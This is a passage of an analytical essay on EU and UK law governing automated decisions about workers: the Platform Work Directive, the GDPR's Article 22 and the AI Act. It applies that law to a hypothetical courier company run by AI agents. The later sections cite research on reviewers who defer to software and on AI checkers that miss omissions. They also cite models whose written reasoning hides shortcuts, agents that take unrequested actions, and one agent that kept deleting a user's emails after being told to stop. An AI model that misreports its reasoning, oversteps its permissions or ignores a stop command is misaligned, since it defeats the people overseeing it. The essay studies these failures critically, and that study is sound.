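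Platforms must consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to introduce or substantially change automated systems. If a platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it must also pay the reasonable costs of an expert to help the representatives. The Amsterdam and Bologna rulings gave unions nothing comparable. Consultation can also take place before a pricing system causes losses, while litigation rarely can.

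The rights to consultation and an expert apply only to employees' representatives. Representatives of the self-employed can obtain information and request reviews, but only to protect personal data. Employment status therefore still matters for collective rights. If Uber's drivers are self-employed, their representatives could learn the main parameters of a new pay system but would have no right to be consulted about it.

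### Where the directive stops

The Platform Work Directive covers only digital labour platforms, so it does not apply to Amazon's warehouse workers in Winsen. The German government was not planning to extend the rules to other workplaces, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). An office worker whose manager follows a software recommendation must therefore rely mainly on the GDPR and, later, the AI Act.

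The directive also covers only work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it would not help the British drivers in the Amsterdam cases. A driver in Lisbon would benefit once Portugal had implemented it.

### National laws at the deadline

Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia implemented the directive on time. About ten other countries had completed consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the rules, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws granting employment status to platform workers.

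*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law to implement the Platform Work Directive. The French labour minister had said that France would be late. The Czech government expected the main provisions of its draft law to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026).

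The Dutch delay matters most for the Uber and Ola litigation. The Dutch government consulted on a draft Platform Work Act (*Wet platformwerk*) from 29 June to 24 August 2026 (Eurofound, 2026). The bill combines the presumption of employment with the rules on algorithms and data, and would also amend the minimum wage law. Until parliament passes it, a Dutch driver cannot enforce the directive's human-decision rule directly against Uber. Dutch courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where possible, but they cannot use the directive to override clear national rules.

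The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU Court of Justice, which can fine them. Simet and Bacciarelli note that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The platform work directive states that it is not a valid reason for lowering the protection platform workers already have.

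### The AI Act and employment

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers conventional employers as well as platforms. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit people, decide on promotion or termination, allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using one at work.

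Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act applies only to AI. Its preamble excludes software that carries out rules written entirely by people. Uber's rule on cancellation fees, which compared a few figures from a driver's record, might therefore fall outside the Act. Matching drivers by location alone might not count as high-risk, but matching them by their past behaviour probably would.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so driver 3 could use this right if Uber's fraud software counted as high-risk AI. An employee could also use it if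 a manager had relied on a software rating to refuse a promotion.

The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so drivers 1, 2 and 4 would continue to rely on the GDPR. Platform workers with rights under the directive will also have less need for Article 86, so it may matter most in offices, shops and warehouses. It is unclear how much detail an explanation of an AI system's "role" must give about the system's logic.

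Most of these duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk employment systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in May the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The deal also set dates for the separate duty to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Council gave final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

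It is less certain when Article 86 takes effect, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. It may formally have applied since August 2026, but it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which the new timetable delays, so a worker who relied on it before December 2027 would face a strong objection. Even after that date, most systems already in use will fall outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

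### Proposals to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The exceptions would remain the same, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The EU Court of Justice is considering that question in the Austrian case about paying by invoice, and the proposal would settle it in companies' favour.

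The amendment would make it easier for Uber to justify automatic matching and pricing, and perhaps some deactivations. Uber would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract. Drivers 1, 2 and 4 would keep their rights to an explanation and to contest the decision. In EU countries that have implemented the directive, a person would still have to decide on suspensions. The amendment would therefore matter more for pay and ride offers, and for workers outside platforms.

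The proposal is not law, and member states have shown little enthusiasm for it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text dropped the change. Member states still have to reach a deal with the Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

Britain has already loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new provisions, in effect since February 2026, companies may generally make significant decisions by automated means without needing a contract, consent or a specific law. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or union membership. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and requires anyone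 assessing that involvement to consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

Under these British rules, Uber could let software close an account for fraud, provided it did not use sensitive data. Uber would have to tell the driver about the decision and let the driver respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A message that only called the decision final would probably breach these safeguards. The driver could no longer argue that Uber needed an exception before automating the decision.

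A British driver may still be able to use the stricter EU rule as long as Uber's Dutch company handles drivers' data. If Uber moved this responsibility to a British company, drivers in Britain could lose access to that rule.

### The international standard

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch urge governments to ratify it as a global minimum. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and gives a driver no immediate claim against Uber. Ratification could matter most in countries outside the EU, including Britain, where the Platform Work Directive does not apply.

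## Whether these rulings would reach more capable autonomous systems

Uber's fraud software applied fixed rules, and its staff took the final step. AI agents, by contrast, are programs, usually built on large language models, that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person specifying each one. No European court appears to have ruled on a company that uses AI agents to manage its workers, so this section applies the existing legal tests to a hypothetical case.

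A large courier company in the EU uses four agents. One assigns parcels, one sets the pay for each delivery, one handles complaints, and one proposes account closures and writes a short summary of each case. An employee must approve every closure and approves 600 in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds. One of the 600 closures is for a courier whom three customers reported for missing parcels. The courier had left the parcels with neighbours and uploaded photographs. But the complaints agent omitted the photographs from its notes, so the closure agent's summary doesn't mention them.

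### Discrimination and loss of income

The test for indirect discrimination still applies, because it depends on what happens to workers, not on how the software works. Suppose the company closes the accounts of 3% of couriers over 50 in a year, but only 1% of younger couriers' accounts. The company could then have to justify itself, which is difficult if nobody there can explain why the agent proposes more closures for older couriers. Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor, also stresses in a discussion paper that existing norms such as discrimination law still apply when software makes the decision (Adams-Prassl 2025, in *Should we ban automated decisions?*).

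Frequent updates could complicate the evidence. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, a year's figures combine six versions, and the company may argue that the current one treats everyone equally. Deliveroo had to pay damages in Bologna even though it had dropped its ranking. A court can therefore award damages for past harm, but may find it harder to order changes to a system the company has already replaced.

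The significance threshold in Article 22 of the GDPR would also apply to more capable systems. Losing an account is clearly significant. If the pay agent lowers each offer by 20 cents and a courier makes 100 deliveries a week, the courier loses €20 a week. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal would probably consider this significant because the system determines income, while the District Court might not have. They would disagree in the same way if a simple formula set the pay.

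### What a reviewer can do in 48 seconds

The company will say that Article 22 does not apply because an employee decides on closures. EU guidelines that Adams-Prassl reproduces state that a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and that a reviewer should consider all the relevant data. In 48 seconds, an employee reading at a typical speed of 240 words a minute can read about 190 words. The employee can read the summary but can't open the courier's delivery history, and has no reason to look for photographs that the summary does not mention.

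The company would have difficulty showing that this review was much more than symbolic, as Uber did with three drivers. The agent's recommendation might even count as the decision, because the employee relies on it so strongly. If Article 22 applies, the company needs an exception. It could hardly argue that automation was necessary, because spending ten minutes on each of the 600 closures would take 100 hours, or a day's work for 13 people.

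The test for human involvement works in this case, largely because 48 seconds is so short. It would be harder to apply if a company used AI to produce the evidence that judges look for. The Court of Appeal wanted signs that Uber's staff had influenced the outcome, and it gave weight to the interview with driver 3. An AI agent could phone all 600 couriers and write a different review note for each, without an employee reading any of it. A court would then have to find out who conducted each interview and whether the reviewer used it. Records of how long each file stayed open would be more useful to the court than the notes.

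Proving that a reviewer deferred to the software is even harder. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expert testimony is for now the only viable way to prove automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Few couriers who have just lost their income can pay for an expert, so it remains important that the Amsterdam court required the company to answer a plausible account in detail.

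### How well people catch automated errors

A hiring experiment gave people about as much time as the courier company does. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened applicants in 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview, which left at most 48 seconds per CV. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience did not appear to change this.

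The candidates were about equally qualified by design, so following the recommendation had little downside for participants. They might have resisted more if the AI had preferred someone clearly unsuitable.

Professionals in a European experiment deferred much less, but this did not prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from one that used both. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

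Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. They also often ignored both systems, choosing the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time even when the gap was large, though most would have earned more in the experiment by always following the advice. The discriminatory system still shifted choices against women. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

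Given these results, the rate at which reviewers overrule software is weaker evidence. If the courier company's employee rejected 60 of 600 proposed closures, this would show some independence, but not that those 60 were the mistaken ones.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to the courier case. In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, such as sending messages or spending money, and seven went beyond what the user had requested. The table shows how many of these unrequested actions went through under each form of supervision.

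| Who gave permission | Unrequested actions that went through |
|---|---|
| The participant, for each action | 40% |
| A second AI model, for each action | 46% |
| The participant, through rules set in advance | 60% |

Setting rules in advance worked worst, mainly because participants rarely committed to a firm rule. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. They had only 18 actions to consider, while the courier reviewer had 600, though a trained reviewer should know better what to look for.

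Even experts can miss most of the errors in the work they review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which physicians checked AI-drafted patient messages and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. Suppose 30 of the 600 proposed closures are based on a mistake and the courier company's employee catches errors at the same rate. The employee would stop eight to ten of those closures, and at least 20 couriers would wrongly lose their accounts that day.

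Other research is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts working on tasks from their own field, while many of the others used online participants with little reason to be careful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A trained reviewer with enough time and responsibility for mistakes might therefore do much better than these experiments suggest.

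The courier company provides neither the time nor, probably, the motivation. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that under time pressure they prioritized finishing a task over understanding how the AI had produced its output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on AI for long periods can lose the skills they need to check it. None of the experiments tested account closures or hundreds of decisions a day, so their percentages can't be applied directly to the courier company.

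Sending fewer cases to people would give them more time for each. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers, while Anthropic and Perplexity have warned of approval fatigue, in which people start approving requests without examining them. Selective review could work for parcel assignments. But every account closure has a high impact, so the courier company would have to hire more reviewers or propose fewer closures.

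### When a second AI does the reviewing

The company could instead use another AI to check the closure agent's proposals. The closures would still fall under Article 22, because a second program's agreement is not human involvement. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU Court of Justice required individual re-examination "by non-automated means" before a measure that adversely affects someone. The case concerned government surveillance of phone and internet data, but the court's reason, that automated analysis makes some errors, applies equally to couriers.

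A second AI might still catch more mistakes than a hurried employee. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they found 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would matter if an employee had to check each one.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, made by Litvak deleting information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that AI systems checking clinical notes also struggle to detect omissions, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested made detection reliable enough to use. This is a serious problem for the courier with the photographs. A checking agent that receives only the summary has nothing to compare it with, so it would at least need the original delivery records.

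A second AI is also less independent than a second person. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, found that the overlap between two AI reviewers averaged 21.0%, compared with 3.1% between two humans. Two agents built on similar models may therefore miss the same mistakes.

A company's instructions to its checking agent can weaken the check further. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI check figures in briefs that another had drafted. When Lijo told the checker that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the checker examined seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief. A wrong figure then got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the checker had the true rate. The experiment was small and used one model, but a courier company could easily make the same mistake by describing its closure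 agent as highly reliable.

Article 22 of the GDPR suits more capable systems poorly because it depends so heavily on whether a person took part in the decision. An employee's quick look at a summary might count as human involvement if the company can make it appear thorough, even though a careful automated check of the full file would not. A company could combine automated and human review by having an AI search for missing evidence and giving an employee enough time to investigate what it finds.

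### Explaining a decision without fixed weights

A platform whose software gives a fixed 25 points for a new phone can meet the standards for explanations set by both the EU Court of Justice and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The closure agent bases its recommendation on all the text it receives, without a list of points, and the importance of one fact may depend on all the others.

The company could send the courier the agent's own written reasons, for example that three parcels went missing in ten days. These are easy to understand, but they may not be what led to the recommendation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek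 R1 did so 39% of the time. Those models are old, but Mitchell and colleagues say that current agents can also give misleading accounts of their own behaviour.

Training can make the written reasons less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

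A courier company could create a similar problem while trying to comply with the law. Suppose it penalises the closure agent during training for mentioning sick leave in its reasons. The agent might stop mentioning sick leave but still recommend closing the accounts of couriers who have been ill. This is only an analogy, because Google's result concerns shortcuts, but nobody could rule the problem out by reading the agent's reasons.

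Testing the agent would be more informative. Suppose the company runs it 100 times on the courier's file and it recommends closure 92 times. If the company removes one of the three complaints, the agent still recommends closure 88 times. If the company adds the photographs, the number falls to 15. Results like these would show the courier which evidence matters, without relying on the agent's account of itself. Such testing would also fit the EU court's suggestion that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result.

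To run such tests later, the company must keep the file and the same version of the agent. Keeping the file of one closed account in case of a challenge is much easier to justify than storing all scanner data, as Amazon did in France.

Even accurate test results may not satisfy lawyers. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision. One showed how much each factor contributed, while another compared the applicant with a similar person who got a different result. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The sample was small, as nine of the experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews, but a courier without legal training would probably have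 at least as much trouble.

The right to an explanation still applies, because the GDPR has no exception for systems that are hard to explain. A company that chooses such a system takes the legal risk. But the explanation is harder to check. SyRI was impossible to verify because the Dutch government withheld its risk model, whereas the courier company could disclose everything it has and still leave a judge unsure why the agent recommended closure.

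### Who answers for a supplier's agents

Even if the courier company bought its agents from another firm, it remains responsible under the GDPR as long as it decides why and how the agents use couriers' data. But the supplier may hold the records a courier needs, and it may have more money to pay damages.

An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, could show how far a supplier is liable for discrimination. Workday sells human resources software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that its AI features discriminate on the basis of race, age and disability. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he argues that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. He does not claim that it was his prospective employer.

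The federal court in northern California allowed this argument to proceed partly because it wanted to avoid loopholes in liability, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had supported Mobley on this point.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants over 40 join a collective age discrimination claim. It treated the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a single policy that affected all of them, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. The couriers could similarly challenge the company's practice of letting agents select accounts to close, even if they could not identify a fixed rule behind the closures.

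The claim relies on disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using this theory in enforcement, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, according to HR Dive. The judge, Rita Lin, disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

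On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify further classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. Workday said each employer chose whether to switch on the features and how to configure them. It also said there was no evidence its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

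Workday also pointed out that applicants reported being rejected or hearing nothing both at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is relevant, but most job applications end that way. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications were rejected, with and without the feature. Workday said the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties had exchanged did not include it.

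The supplier of the courier company's agents would find it harder than Workday to argue that it made none of the decisions. Workday says that recruiters decide whom to reject, but the courier company's employee approves a closure every 48 seconds, which an American court could see as evidence that the company had delegated the decision. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling might make the supplier responsible for a recommendation on which the company strongly relies, but only if the supplier also decides why and how to use the data. Neither case deals with a supplier that builds its agents on a third firm's model.

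### Harms these laws miss

Article 22 does not cover a decision that uses no personal data. Suppose the pay agent cuts every delivery fee in one district by 8% because of falling demand and fine weather. A courier who earns €500 a week there loses €40 a week, even though the agent has evaluated nothing about that courier. If the company is a platform, it might have to disclose how the pay system works, but the courier would need a contract, a minimum wage or a collective agreement to recover the money.

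Harm to a group can also go unnoticed when each person loses only a little. The pay agent might learn the lowest fee each courier will accept and gradually reduce average pay by 3%. The agent would be using personal data, but an explanation of one courier's pay would not reveal the overall decline. Discrimination law helps only if the loss falls disproportionately on a protected group, and couriers who rarely refuse work are not one.

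Agents could act on a decision so quickly that reversing it later would not undo all its effects. Within a minute of an account closure, they could cancel the courier's bookings, give the route to someone else and report a suspected theft to a licensing authority. Reopening the account two weeks later would not restore the lost work or withdraw the report. The Uber driver who also lost a London licence needed a separate court ruling to get it back.

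Even someone watching an agent may be unable to stop it in time. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Supervision gets harder with more agents because there are more actions to follow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that human oversight can break down long before anyone notices a specific failure.

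### Better enforcement or new duties

The argument for relying on existing law is strongest for account closures. A 48-second review would probably fail the Amsterdam test already, and the company must explain its decisions however complicated its software is. The Dutch regulator's 2026 fine against Uber shows that breaching Article 22 can be expensive. On this view, the main problem is that such fines come too late, and more inspectors would help more than another statute that companies could also ignore.

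Supporters of new duties can answer that enforcement does not help where no rule applies, as with the district pay cut. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, call for more impact assessments and for rules that cover unintentional as well as intentional harm. An assessment before the company introduced its pay agent could examine average earnings in each district, even if the agent used no personal data.

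Existing models of human oversight may also suit agents poorly. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the usual models were designed for a system that gives a person one result to assess. In the courier case, the decisive mistake happened earlier, when the complaints agent left out the photographs. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build pauses into agents' work at important points, and employers to train reviewers, rotate them and help them keep their skills.

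Adams-Prassl accepts that existing law matters but questions whether a general ban on automated decisions is sensible, because human intervention sometimes makes decisions worse. He suggests banning automation for specific decisions, such as dismissal, and using other safeguards elsewhere. Workers could help design a system before it is introduced, challenge individual decisions afterwards, and benefit from regular reviews of its overall effects. Regular reviews would address the 3% decline in pay better than having a person approve each offer.

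Combining existing law with new rules seems most convincing. Regulators can already act against superficial reviews of account closures, but irreversible actions and pay cuts made without personal data need additional rules. A law could require a company to wait two days before closing an account, unless the courier poses an immediate danger. The employee reviewing the case would still need enough time, but the courier could send the photographs before losing any work.

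Regulators could also ask for better evidence of human review under current law, since the GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply. The courier company could add ten deliberately mistaken proposals to each day's 600 and record how many the employee rejects, with a safeguard to keep the tests from closing real accounts. If the employee had rejected only 60 of the 200 mistaken proposals after 20 working days, the company could hardly call the review meaningful, however detailed its notes were.
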